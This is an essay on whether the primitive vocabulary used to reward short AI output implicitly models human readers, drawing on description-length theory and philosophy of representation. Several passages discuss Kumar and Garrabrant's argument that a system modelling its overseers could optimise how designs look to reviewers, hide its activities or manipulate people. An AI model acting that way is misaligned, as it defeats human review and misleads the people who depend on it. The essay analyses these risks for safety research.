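# Human-chosen primitive sets as implicit models of human cognition

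## Description length and the readers it is meant to serve

A formal language starts from basic terms, called primitives, that its users take as given and combine to build everything else. Examples are the connectives of a logic ("and", "or", "not") and the built-in operations of a programming language. A language's primitive set is the full list of its primitives, together with the length or weight that the designer assigns to each. The choice of primitive set determines which ideas have short descriptions in the language and which have long ones.

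This matters for a family of proposals in AI safety in which designers confine a capable AI system to a technical domain, such as theorem proving or circuit design, and keep it, as far as they can, from learning how people think. They might train it on formal problems or in a simulated world instead of on human writing. People still have to judge the output before they act on it, so the designers reward output that is correct, which a program can often check, and short when written in a language whose primitives humans have picked. They hope people will be able to follow short output in familiar terms. Nobody rates the output during training, and no component predicts what a reader would think.

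Whoever chose the primitives presumably had readers in mind, so the vocabulary may contain an implicit model of those readers, even though no component is called a predictor.

### Correct output that few people can read

A system can pass a correctness check without being understandable, and mathematics in late 2026 shows how wide the gap between correctness and understanding can be. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with a formal version at about 42%. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts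 over a sign error.

Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior academic tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. For an earlier batch of ten results, OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that after the October release the company promised better exposition next time.

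A Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies, so it can't be relied on to help the reader of a bad paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with the accompanying Lean code. The team found that the code does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. If so, a reader of the paper is studying a different proof from the one the computer checked.

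The gap became extreme in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude and published as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow, which is more or less what a reward for brevity should do in advance.

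Size is only part of the problem. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the October release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complain that the proofs are dense, and they argue that a theorem joins shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. Rewarding brevity could make the proofs denser. A compressed computer file, for example, is about as short as its contents allow, but people can't read it. Brevity helps readers only when the short expressions use terms they already know, so the design depends mostly on the choice of terms.

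### Why some designers want no model of the reader

Designers could get readable output more directly by asking people to rate explanations, fitting a predictor to the ratings (a learned reader model), and training the system to score well on it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) gave reasons to be wary of this whole approach. They used "human model" to mean, roughly, anything in a system that represents how people judge or choose, such as an accurate predictor of which outcomes people will approve. They distinguished such approval from what people would want on reflection, since a reviewer with limited time and information can approve of something bad.

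Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that how much this should reassure the engineers depends on whether the system had information about what reviewers find convincing. A design that looks good probably does so because it is good, unless the system had that information, in which case it may have optimised the design's appearance.

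Suppose one design in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 designs they approve 9 good ones and 9 bad ones, so approval raises the chance that a design is good from 10% to 50%. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers like, and reviewers also approve 90% of its bad designs. They then approve 9 good designs and 81 bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is 10%, the same as before review, so approval no longer helps the engineers tell good designs from bad ones.

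Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits learned about one thing by knowing another. A system that models people produces outputs that share more information with the judgement of the people who audit it, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to an exam, where the mark of a student who studies past papers instead of the subject increasingly reflects skill at passing the exam rather than knowledge of the subject. Leaving people out of the model does not fully remove the bias, because engineers who rebuild a system until its output passes review also select for output that fools them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker.

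Their other argument that bears on the design is that a good psychological model of its overseers makes it easier for a system to hide its activities from them or talk them into something. The model helps the system work out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. A system built to model people accurately is therefore close to one that manipulates them, and an ordinary bug might be enough to turn it into one. A system that knows only about proteins or circuits would have to change more before it could manipulate people.

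Kumar and Garrabrant did not present these conceptual arguments as decisive. The audit argument in particular is comparative. Output can look good to people by accident, and a system that satisfies people's preferences at all must contain some information about those preferences, if only from the task they gave it.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the question with Garrabrant in 2021, accepted much of the worry about manipulation but disagreed about where to put the effort. He thinks success with very little human modelling is unlikely, and would rather see work on better human oversight. One reason is that a system can learn general reasoning from people far more easily than through something like a rerun of evolution. Another is that a system picks up information about people when they oversee its reasoning and reward or correct it, so a strict ban on such information would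 rule out much of the oversight that might keep the system safe.

Garrabrant answered that overseers may one day be able to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He had much less hope that they could tell a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them in order to deceive. He and Shah disagreed about how good oversight can get, and neither had data on that. They were closer on narrow technical work. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that some science needs no model of people, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

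Shah also argued that how much a system learns about people depends more on the task than on the training method, but he made an exception relevant to the brevity reward. In a field like physics, the results carry little information about people. Feedback on the process that produced them carries much more, perhaps ten times as much, Shah guessed, though he admitted to making up the figure. Readability is a matter of process, since two proofs of one theorem have the same result, but a reader may be able to follow only one of them. A designer who wants readable proofs without human raters needs an automatic rule for scoring readability, and length in a chosen language is about the simplest one available.

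### Primitives, codes and the budget of short words

The description length of something, in a given language, is the length of the shortest expression for it in that language. Length can be measured in symbols or in bits (binary digits). Counting in bits requires a code, which assigns each symbol its own string of 0s and 1s. The length of that string is the number of bits the symbol adds to the expression.

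Codes for this purpose are usually prefix-free, which means that no symbol's string is the beginning of another symbol's string. A computer reading a message from left to right can then always find where each symbol ends, without commas or spaces.

The rule makes short strings scarce. If the designer gives one symbol the string 0, every other symbol's string has to start with 1, and half of all the possibilities have gone on a single symbol. A string of two digits uses up a quarter of the possibilities, a string of three digits an eighth, and a string of *l* digits a share of 2^(−*l*). These shares cannot overlap, so together they cannot exceed the whole:

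2^(−*l*₁) + 2^(−*l*₂) + … + 2^(−*l*ₙ) ≤ 1

This is Kraft's inequality, which Leon Kraft proved in 1949. Once the shares add up to 1, the designer can shorten one symbol's string only by lengthening another's. Suppose there are six symbols, two with strings of two digits and four with strings of three. Each two-digit string takes a share of 1/4 and each three-digit string takes 1/8, so the total is 2/4 + 4/8 = 1. If the designer then shortens one of the three-digit strings to two digits, other strings have to grow; for instance, two of the other three-digit strings could grow to four.

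The simplest choice is to give every symbol the same description length. Each of *n* symbols then takes log₂ *n* bits, which is 2 bits for four symbols and 3 bits for eight. When *n* is not a power of two, the length is not a whole number. Five symbols, for example, take about 2.32 bits each. No single string has 2.32 digits, but a code can get arbitrarily close to that average by encoding long runs of symbols together.

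### Two ideas in three languages

A toy case shows how much depends on the choice of primitives. Suppose the system has to describe sets of objects, and the language has the words *red* and *square* plus some logical connectives, all at equal cost. It uses prefix notation, in which the connective comes before the things it connects, so that "red or square" becomes *or red square* and no brackets are necessary. (The word "prefix" has nothing to do with prefix-free codes here.)

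Take two ideas. "Red or square" covers objects that are red, square or both. "Exactly one of red and square" leaves out the red squares. In a language with the primitives *and*, *or*, *not*, *red* and *square*, the first idea takes three symbols. The second takes eight:

*and or red square not and red square*

Read from the left, this comes to "(red or square) and not (red and square)". No shorter expression in this language will do.

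Now let the designer add a sixth primitive, *xor*, which means "exactly one of the two". The second idea shrinks to *xor red square*, three symbols, the same as the first. Logicians also know that a single connective can do the work of all the others. This is *nand* (a contraction of "not and"), which means "not both", and a designer with a taste for economy might keep it and drop the rest. "Not red" is then *nand red red*, and the two ideas become:

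*nand nand red red nand square square*

*nand nand red nand red square nand square nand red square*

| Primitives | Bits per symbol | "Red or square" | "Exactly one of red and square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *and, or, not, red, square* | 2.32 | 3 symbols, 7.0 bits | 8 symbols, 18.6 bits |
| *and, or, not, xor, red, square* | 2.58 | 3 symbols, 7.8 bits | 3 symbols, 7.8 bits |
| *nand, red, square* | 1.58 | 7 symbols, 11.1 bits | 11 symbols, 17.4 bits |

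Suppose the system has seen no red squares. Both descriptions then fit the observations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the reward for brevity. "Red or square" is 11.6 bits shorter in the first language and 6.3 bits shorter in the third, while in the second the two descriptions are the same length. These differences come only from the list of primitives. If a red square turns up later, only one of the descriptions will apply to it, so the designer's choice of connectives affects the content of the description readers receive as well as its wording.

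The table also shows how Kraft's inequality limits the supply of short codes. The expression *or red square* is identical in the first two languages, but its code is 0.8 bits longer in the second because *xor* uses some of the short strings. A designer who adds a primitive for every idea that readers might want makes the code for every other word longer.

Counting bits and counting symbols can rank the languages differently. "Exactly one of red and square" takes more symbols with *nand* than with *and*, *or* and *not*, but fewer bits, because a language with only three symbols needs fewer bits for each. The lower bit count doesn't make the *nand* version easier to read, since hardly anyone who saw its eleven words without explanation would guess what they mean. A score in bits measures how compactly a machine can store an expression under a particular code, so it reflects a reader's effort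 only as well as the code was fitted to the reader.

All three languages can express every combination of red and square, so checking correctness gives the designer no basis for choosing among them. The invariance theorem limits the difference in description length between two general-purpose languages to a constant, but that constant may be much larger than an 11.6-bit gap. To decide whether to make *xor* a primitive, the designer has to ask whether the people who will read the output find "exactly one of the two" a simple idea.

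## What it means for a vocabulary to contain a model of its readers

If a designer makes *xor* a primitive because readers find "exactly one of the two" simple, the language reflects a fact about those readers. Calling the language an implicit model of its readers could mean at least three different things, and one can be true while the others are false.

The claim that a vocabulary contains a model of its readers could mean that the vocabulary carries information about them, the way a shoe carries information about the length of its wearer's foot.

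The claim that a vocabulary contains a model of its readers could mean that the vocabulary is used in place of a prediction about them. This happens if a system scores readability by how long a description is when written in the vocabulary, instead of predicting what readers would think of it. The vocabulary may be a good or bad substitute for that prediction.

To say that a vocabulary contains a model of its readers could also mean that someone can use the vocabulary to predict how readers will respond to ideas its designers never considered.

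### How to test each claim

The philosopher Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a definition that makes the claim about information exact. One thing carries information about another if learning the state of one changes the probability of some state of the other. The fact that *a* is F carries information about whether *b* is G if

P(*b* is G | *a* is F) ≠ P(*b* is G)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

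A vocabulary carries information about its readers if seeing it helps a stranger infer what they find simple. Suppose half of all groups of readers find the idea of *xor* ("exactly one of the two") simple. A designer who asks the readers makes *xor* a primitive 90% of the time when they find it simple and 10% of the time when they don't. A stranger who sees *xor* on the list can then raise the probability that these readers find the idea simple from 50% to 90%. If the designer had tossed a coin instead, the probability would stay at 50%. To show that vocabularies carry this information, a researcher would have to compare vocabularies made for different groups and check that they differ when the readers do.

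Shea also requires the correlation to hold across a range of cases for a single reason before he counts the information as something an organism can exploit. Someone who learns the correlation in a few cases can then extend it to others. He imagines a person who falls ill after eating meat of a certain shade of green, where the color is a sign of a bacterium, and who then avoids leaves of the same shade. If the leaves contain a plant toxin, the person is only accidentally right to avoid them.

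To find out whether a vocabulary stands in for readers, a researcher has to examine the system that uses it as well as the list itself. One test is to scramble the lengths. If the output stays correct but becomes harder to read, the lengths were serving as a readability judgement. Another test is to replace the lengths with scores from a learned reader model and see whether the rest of the system can use them in the same way.

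Shea's theory of representation has a similar structure. As Egan summarises it, an internal state represents something when it has a usable relation to task-relevant features of the world and the way the system processes it is crucial to performing the task. Shea's toy example is a vehicle that moves along a line towards a charging point. An internal register tracks its position, and the vehicle sets its speed from the difference between that reading and a stored target. The vehicle reaches the charger when the register is accurate, but stops in the wrong place when noise disturbs it. Similarly, how well code lengths match readers' difficulties would explain why a system's output is or isn't readable.

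A vocabulary can be a model of its readers even if it is wrong about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) says any theory of how scientific models work must allow for this, because an inaccurate model misrepresents its target but still represents it. A system that scores readability with an inaccurate word list depends on that list as much as it would on an accurate one.

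The claim about new predictions corresponds to what philosophers call surrogative reasoning, or studying a model to draw conclusions about the thing modelled. The same entry discusses the suggestion that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody says it does. Critics reply that nobody could learn anything about Madagascar by examining the salt shaker. Tree rings are more useful because, as Shea points out, a person who has counted the rings of a few trees of known age can date a tree with 42 rings without having seen 42 rings before.

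The three toy languages from the previous section can be used this way with the added rule that longer expressions are harder for readers. The idea "both or neither" covers red squares and objects that are neither red nor square. It played no part in the choice of primitives, but its length can still be measured in each language by its shortest expression. The table shows the number of symbols in that expression for this idea and three others.

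| Idea | With *and, or, not* | With *and, or, not, xor* | With *nand* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both red and square" | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| "Not both" | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| "Exactly one" | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| "Both or neither" | 8 | 4 | 11 |

A designer may add *xor* only to express "exactly one", but doing so also halves the length of "both or neither", which can now be written as *not xor red square*. Under the rule that longer expressions are harder to understand, this changes the prediction for "both or neither" from much harder than "not both" to about as easy. A language whose only connective is *nand* implies that "not both" is easier than "both", which few people would expect.

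Experimenters could give readers ideas like these and check whether the order by length matches the order by difficulty. A fair test needs ideas that the designer did not use when choosing the lengths. Testing the others would show only that the designer had recorded some facts about readers correctly. The experiment tests the rule and the list together, because difficulty can't be predicted from the list alone.

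### Tasks that leak information about their makers

Kumar and Garrabrant define "human model" broadly at the start of *Thoughts on Human Models*. The term covers models learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour and approval, or from the processes that produce those expressions. It also covers models that imitate other aspects of human thinking, even when nobody built them to capture preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant narrow the term to procedures for evaluating preferences, such as people's approval, when they discuss the dangers.

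A vocabulary whose lengths are chosen to match what readers find simple arguably meets the wide definition, because it models one aspect of human thinking. It fits the narrow definition less well, because readers can easily follow an argument and still reject it.

Under the heading "Implicit Human Models", Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even tasks that seem independent of people carry a little information about the human motives behind them. They give this as one reason why human models are hard to avoid. They don't discuss hand-picked vocabularies, but this passage comes closest. The transit system task in their main example is hard to specify without modelling people, because people will use the system. Puzzles are more abstract, but they still contain information about their designers, especially if the designers tuned them to encode problems that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant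 also mention work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on using information about human preferences that is latent in the world.

This passage supports only the claim about information. A system could solve thousands of puzzles without using the information they contain about their designers. That information may also be about the designers rather than the readers, because a vocabulary primarily reflects what its designer thinks about readers, and the designer may be mistaken. If a shoemaker guesses customers' sizes, the shoes carry information about the guesses, but they carry information about the customers' feet only if the guesses are good.

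### Chips, surveys and keyboards

A chip designer might pick a language whose only connective is *nand* because nand gates alone can build any logic circuit. The designer would make the same choice whoever read the output, so it gives no information about which connectives readers find simple. The language's other words still give a little information about people, since a designer working for creatures without colour vision would have had no reason to include *red*.

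Suppose engineers reuse this language in a reward for brevity, perhaps because it is already on their computers. The language then stands in for readers, because the system uses it to decide which of two correct outputs is more readable. The system will decide badly, because it would rate "not both" as more readable than "both" wherever the two fit the facts equally well. A vocabulary can therefore stand in for readers without containing any useful information about them.

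Suppose designers ask 500 readers to rate the simplicity of 200 terms and keep the 40 rated simplest. The resulting list carries information about those readers almost by construction, but it doesn't stand in for them if no system uses it to score output.

It is still unclear whether the surveyed list supports new predictions, because the readers rated words one at a time, while the reward adds up the lengths of all the words in an expression. Someone who finds *not* and *or* simple can still struggle to follow a sentence with four *not*s in it. The designers would have to test whole expressions to find out whether length predicts their difficulty.

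A stranger could infer from a keyboard layout that its users have fingers and write with an alphabet, and roughly how wide their fingertips are. An ordinary word processor doesn't use the positions of the keys to judge anything about the typist, but a spelling corrector might. If it treats *n* and *m* as easy to confuse because their keys are next to each other, it is using the distance between keys to predict typing errors, including errors in words that the programmers never thought about.

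Both programs have the same keyboard layout, so nobody could tell from the layout alone whether it stands in for typists. Likewise, to tell whether a primitive set stands in for its readers, an inspector has to find out what the system does with it.

### Two identical lists

Suppose a designer spends months choosing primitives and lengths to suit a group of readers, and a random number generator happens to produce the same primitives with the same lengths. If two copies of one system each use one of these lists, they will give the same output for every problem, so readers will find them equally readable. It is less obvious whether both lists are models of those readers.

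By Shea's definition, only the chosen list carries information about readers. The generator was just as likely to produce its list whatever its readers were like, so someone who knows where the list came from learns nothing about readers from it. Hilary Putnam made a similar point with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, because it had no connection with him.

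Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed theories that make representation depend on history in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that such theories try to say, in terms natural science could accept, how a thought can be about something. They rely on functions, meaning what selection or learning favoured a thing for doing. They can't rely on a designer's intentions, because intentions are already about something, which would make the explanation circular. A primitive set is an easier case, because people commonly take an artefact's function to be what its designer meant it to do.

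Dretske started from the idea of indication. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if, in that neighbourhood, the bell never rings without one. Indication leaves no room for error, so Dretske said that a state represents a condition when it has the *function* of indicating it, which it can have even when it fails to do so. On this account, the chosen list can represent readers because the designer picked it to match them, and the random list represents nothing. However, Dretske's definition of indication requires certainty, and hardly any vocabulary will match its readers without exception.

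Millikan's theory is less strict. It places a representation between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has shaped to work together. The representation stands for the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why the consumer exists. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive because the slap coincided with danger often enough. So the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms.

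According to the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Millikan means her theory to cover maps and graphs too, so applying it to a primitive set is only a small extension. The designer would be the producer, and the part of the system that scores output would be the consumer. The scoring works only if short codes go with ideas that readers find easy. A short code for an idea that baffles them is then an error, like a beaver's tail slap when there is no danger. The same short code in the random list would not be an error, because nothing shaped that list to match readers.

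The standard objection to historical theories of mental content is Swampman, an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that comes into existence by accident. Swampman talks just as Davidson would, but historical theories imply that his brain states are about nothing. Dretske answered by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car, in which the needle of the fuel gauge does not move with the fuel. He argued that the gauge can't be broken, though people want to say it is, because nobody designed it to measure fuel. Millikan and Karen Neander argued that intuitions about Swampman are weak evidence, just as people's intuitions in 1700 could not have settled whether water is H₂O.

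The main alternative is Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it currently contributes to whatever the whole system does. The two lists make the same contribution, so they have the same function, and if one is a model of readers then so is the other. Critics object that this leaves no room for malfunction, since a part cannot fail to do what it actually does. Some defenders reply that biology doesn't need the idea of malfunction, and others define it as working in a statistically unusual way. Designers of primitive sets do seem to need some idea of error, because they want to be able to say that the length for *xor* is wrong. An account of what the list currently does provides no standard for that, so the designers would have to supply one by saying what the list is for.

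Shea's view lies between these positions. He imagines an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembling a copy of his toy vehicle by chance. At first there is no right or wrong place for it to stop. After it has recharged at a certain point a few times, those visits help explain why it is still running, and from then on stopping elsewhere counts as a failure. A random list could acquire a function in the same way. If engineers generated a thousand random lists and kept the one whose output readers followed best, those readers would be part of why that list was in use. The list would also carry information about them, since the engineers would probably have kept a different one if the readers had been different.

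It doesn't matter for safety which of these theories is right about the two lists, because if one copy of the system produces an output that misleads its readers, the other copy produces it too. A list's origin matters mainly as evidence about lengths that haven't been tested. Suppose tests show that a list's first fifty lengths match what readers find easy. There is some reason to expect the fifty-first to match as well if a designer picked the list with those readers in mind, but not if a random number generator produced it.

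### Why carrying information is not enough

A vocabulary meets Shea's basic definition if it changes the probability of any fact about readers by any amount. The word *red* does this, and by Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about leaks, so does almost any task that people set. If carrying information about people were enough to make something an implicit human model, every design would contain one, and the term would apply equally to a theorem prover with forty hand-picked words and a system trained on millions of human ratings. Those two carry very different amounts of information, but even a large amount doesn't affect the output unless the system uses it.

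Kumar and Garrabrant worry about how models of humans are used. Their argument about audits applies when a system selects outputs using something that resembles the reviewers' judgement. A vocabulary can play that role only if it stands in for readers. When it does, mistakes in the vocabulary affect the output, because the reward favours short expressions, even ones that readers can't follow.

The argument about manipulation depends on predicting responses to new cases, since a manipulative system has to anticipate people's mistakes. A list that records only what readers think of forty words can't help with this in an unfamiliar situation, though one that correctly predicts their responses to untested ideas could help to some extent.

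How much a model of readers could help a system depends on which responses it predicts. At best, the lengths in the toy languages predict which ideas readers find hard. A system could learn from them that "both or neither" is harder than "both" and still be unable to predict which argument for a new tram line would win over a city council. But readers are probably more likely to miss an error in a passage they find hard, so even predicting difficulty gives some information about where they can be fooled.

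## The argument that choosing short primitives states a belief about readers

A designer who rewards brevity has to choose primitives. There is an argument that this choice always expresses an opinion about readers, even if the designer has kept every other trace of people out of the system. It has four steps:

1. Which correct outputs count as short depends on the primitives and their lengths.
2. The subject matter doesn't determine the primitives.
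3. Designers therefore choose primitives by what they think readers find simple.
4. So the choice of primitives states a belief about readers.

All four steps are open to objections, and the claim about how designers choose needs the most repair.

### Does the choice of language wash out?

Adding *xor* to the toy language of red and square removed a gap of 11.6 bits between two descriptions. One could object, based on the invariance theorem, that toy languages are a special case and that the primitives hardly matter in a language powerful enough for real work.

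Call a language universal if it can express any computation, as general-purpose programming languages can. Let *K*_U(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language U that produces the output *x*. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a number *c* such that, for every *x*,

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The proof uses an interpreter. Because U is universal, someone can write a U program that reads V programs and carries them out. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program turns it into a U program that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on *x*. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, writes that theorists take this result to give description length a certain objectivity.

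The theorem guarantees the order of two outputs only if their lengths in U differ by more than 2*c* bits, because moving from U to V can make one output *c* bits longer and the other *c* bits shorter. Some very simple machines can simulate each other with a few hundred bits. If *c* is 300 and each symbol takes 6 bits, two explanations must differ by more than 100 symbols for the theorem to guarantee their order. Two competing proofs of a lemma could easily differ by less. The constant is likely to be larger for languages with rich vocabularies, because the interpreter has to define every primitive that the other language lacks.

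There is also no general limit on *c*. For any output *x*, such as a thousand-page proof, we can define a new language in which a program that starts with 0 prints *x*, and a program that starts with 1 runs the rest as a program in U. The new language is universal, and its shortest description of the proof is one bit long. For every other output, the shortest description is at most one bit longer than in U.

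Sterkenburg explains that the difference per symbol between two languages shrinks towards zero if someone fixes the languages first and then measures longer and longer sequences, but can be "literally anything" if the sequence is chosen before the languages. People read outputs of limited length, so a guarantee about ever longer ones is little use to them.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, regard rigged languages as a philosophical nuisance and argue that such a language would be absurdly biased, like a computer with some arbitrary long number built into its hardware. They assume that the reference language is natural, meaning that it has no specific biases of this kind, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". This assumption rules out the language with the one-bit proof, but it doesn't help a designer decide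 whether to include *xor*, since a language can be ordinary with or without it.

### Convergence and computability

Defenders of description length have another reply, based on the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His method predicts how a sequence of data will continue by considering every program that could have produced the data so far. A program of *l* bits gets a weight of 2^(−*l*), so short programs count most. Different universal languages give different weights and therefore different predictions, but defenders answer that these differences fade as data accumulates, provided a computer could simulate the process generating the data.

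Another problem is that no computer can run Solomonoff's method, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Defenders answer that computers can approximate the method, for instance by limiting the number of search steps.

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders can't rely on both convergence and approximation. As Sterkenburg restates the dilemma, the promise of convergence holds for the ideal method, which nobody can use, but two approximations that a computer can run may never come to agree. Someone who relies on approximation therefore still has to defend the choice of language.

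The dilemma rests on an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor never learns. At each step, the computer finds a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less and makes it the next digit in the sequence. The sequences that a predictor fails to learn can differ from one predictor to another.

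A reward for brevity has to run on a real computer, so it falls on the approximate side of Neth's dilemma. It is also further from convergence than a predictor, because no later observation corrects the score a proof receives for its length, whereas new data can correct a predictor that starts with a bad language. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a particular universal language look like arguments for particular inductive biases, or assumptions about which patterns to expect. The same is probably true of arguments for a particular list of primitives.

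### A person as the reference language

Even a person can mathematically serve as the reference language. In a thought experiment from an online forum, a simulated human sits in an empty room with an endless notebook, reads instructions in English and writes out data. This counts as a universal language because the instructions can include a Python program and a request to run it by hand.

The two interpreters have very different lengths. Turning a Python program into instructions for the person takes about one extra sentence. Turning instructions for the person into a Python program requires a simulation of a human being. The constant *c* is therefore at least the length of the shortest such simulation, which is presumably enormous.

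The proposer worried that bad explanations would become short. Blaming an event on a witch who lives down the street takes about a dozen words of English, while a Python program would first have to define a woman, a street and a witch. Others in the discussion answered that the instructions have to reproduce the data in full. "A witch did it" doesn't specify what a video of a walk through a building should show, so a description based on the building's layout would still be shorter overall. Another objection was that the person already knows a lot about the world, so the language would contain conclusions that should come from the data.

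Description length in this language measures how much the person needs to be told. The main part of the language is a simulated reader, so designers who want to keep human models out of their systems would reject it. However, designers who add short codes for forty familiar words to a bare programming language also build in assumptions about the reader, though far fewer.

### Green, grue and natural properties

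The word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in 1955, illustrates the claim that the subject matter leaves the primitives open. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some fixed future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before the date.

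Whether "green" or "grue" has the longer definition depends on which words are primitive. If "green" and "blue" are primitive, the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. But Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as primitives would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". For that person, the hypothesis that all emeralds are green is longer than the hypothesis that they are all grue.

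Goodman's own solution was that "green" is entrenched. People have used it in predictions for centuries, and nobody has used "grue" that way. This supports the argument about readers because it bases the choice of primitives on people's habits.

David Lewis's solution instead relies on facts about the world. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are objectively natural. Things that share these properties really resemble each other, and the properties are enough to describe the world completely. His examples of perfectly natural properties came from physics, such as mass and electric charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the perfectly natural ones. Green would be far from perfectly natural, but more natural than grue.

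Lewis held that the laws of nature belong to the system of truths with the best balance of simplicity and strength, and he saw that a bad choice of primitives would ruin the comparison between systems. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a primitive F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory then shortens to "everything is F". To prevent this, Lewis compared theories only in a language whose primitives stand for perfectly natural properties.

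If Lewis is right, some primitives are objectively more natural than others, which is a serious objection to the claim that the subject matter leaves the choice open. But readers couldn't use his primitives, because a description of a bridge in terms of the mass and charge of its particles would be far too long to follow. To get readable output, a designer has to give short codes to words such as "beam" and "load", which are far from perfectly natural. "Beam" may be more natural than some grue-like rival, but that doesn't determine how much shorter its code should be than the code for "cantilever". Designers would also have to find out which properties are natural, and they can't infer this from a short definition in their existing vocabulary without assuming what they want to show.

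### Primitives from compressed descriptions of events

Compression is a more practical way to choose primitives based on the subject matter. Designers could collect many examples from a domain and add a primitive whenever it makes the collection shorter overall, a method known as library learning. If this always led to the same primitives, designers wouldn't need any opinion about readers.

In 1972 the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed that people understand events in terms of about eleven primitive actions, including transfers of possession, movements, transfers of information, and taking something into the body. Critics thought the list merely reflected his intuitions. Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, tested whether a program that only tries to shorten descriptions of events would find the same list.

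He represented each event by the facts that hold before and after it. When John gives Mary a book, "Mary has the book" replaces "John has the book". The program starts with four general operators, which add a fact, remove a fact, move a property from one owner to another, or change a value. It searches for operators that account for each event, looks for recurring patterns, and proposes new operators to cover them. It keeps a new operator only if using it saves more bits than defining it takes. Encoding the gift of the book takes 5 bits with the general operator for moving a property, and 4 bits with an operator that has "has" built in. Defining the new operator takes 5 bits, so five uses offset its definition. The data contained about 110 such events.

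Balogh first ran the program on events he had generated from templates. It produced operators matching four of Schank's primitives, though it kept the one for eating and drinking only in the largest dataset. By his fuller measure, 500 events took 13,807 bits with the program's operators, 15,072 with a hand-written list of seven Schank primitives and 15,453 with the four general operators. These results are weak evidence that Schank's list suits real-world events, because Balogh had sorted most of his templates into Schank's categories before he began.

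Balogh also took 2,000 events from each of two collections based on people's writing. ATOMIC contains crowd workers' statements about everyday events, such as what someone wants or feels afterwards. GLUCOSE contains explanations of causes and effects in short stories. Operators for possession, movement and information appeared in both, but the one for eating and drinking appeared in neither. The seven hand-written Schank primitives accounted for only 9.9% of the ATOMIC events and 31.3% of the GLUCOSE events.

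The program gave the shortest codes to different operators in different collections. Balogh assigns each operator a code of −log₂ *f* bits, where *f* is the operator's share of all uses. The table shows the code lengths calculated from his figures.

| Operator | Share in ATOMIC | Cost to select | Share in GLUCOSE | Cost to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of status | 4% | 4.6 bits | 56% | 0.8 bits |
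| Gain of a possession | 8% | 3.6 bits | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| Change of feeling | 18% | 2.5 bits | 11% | 3.1 bits |
| Change of location | 0.8% | 7.1 bits | 8% | 3.7 bits |

Selecting a change of feeling takes fewer bits than selecting a change of status in ATOMIC, but more in GLUCOSE. Designers who use compression to choose primitives therefore still have to choose which data to compress.

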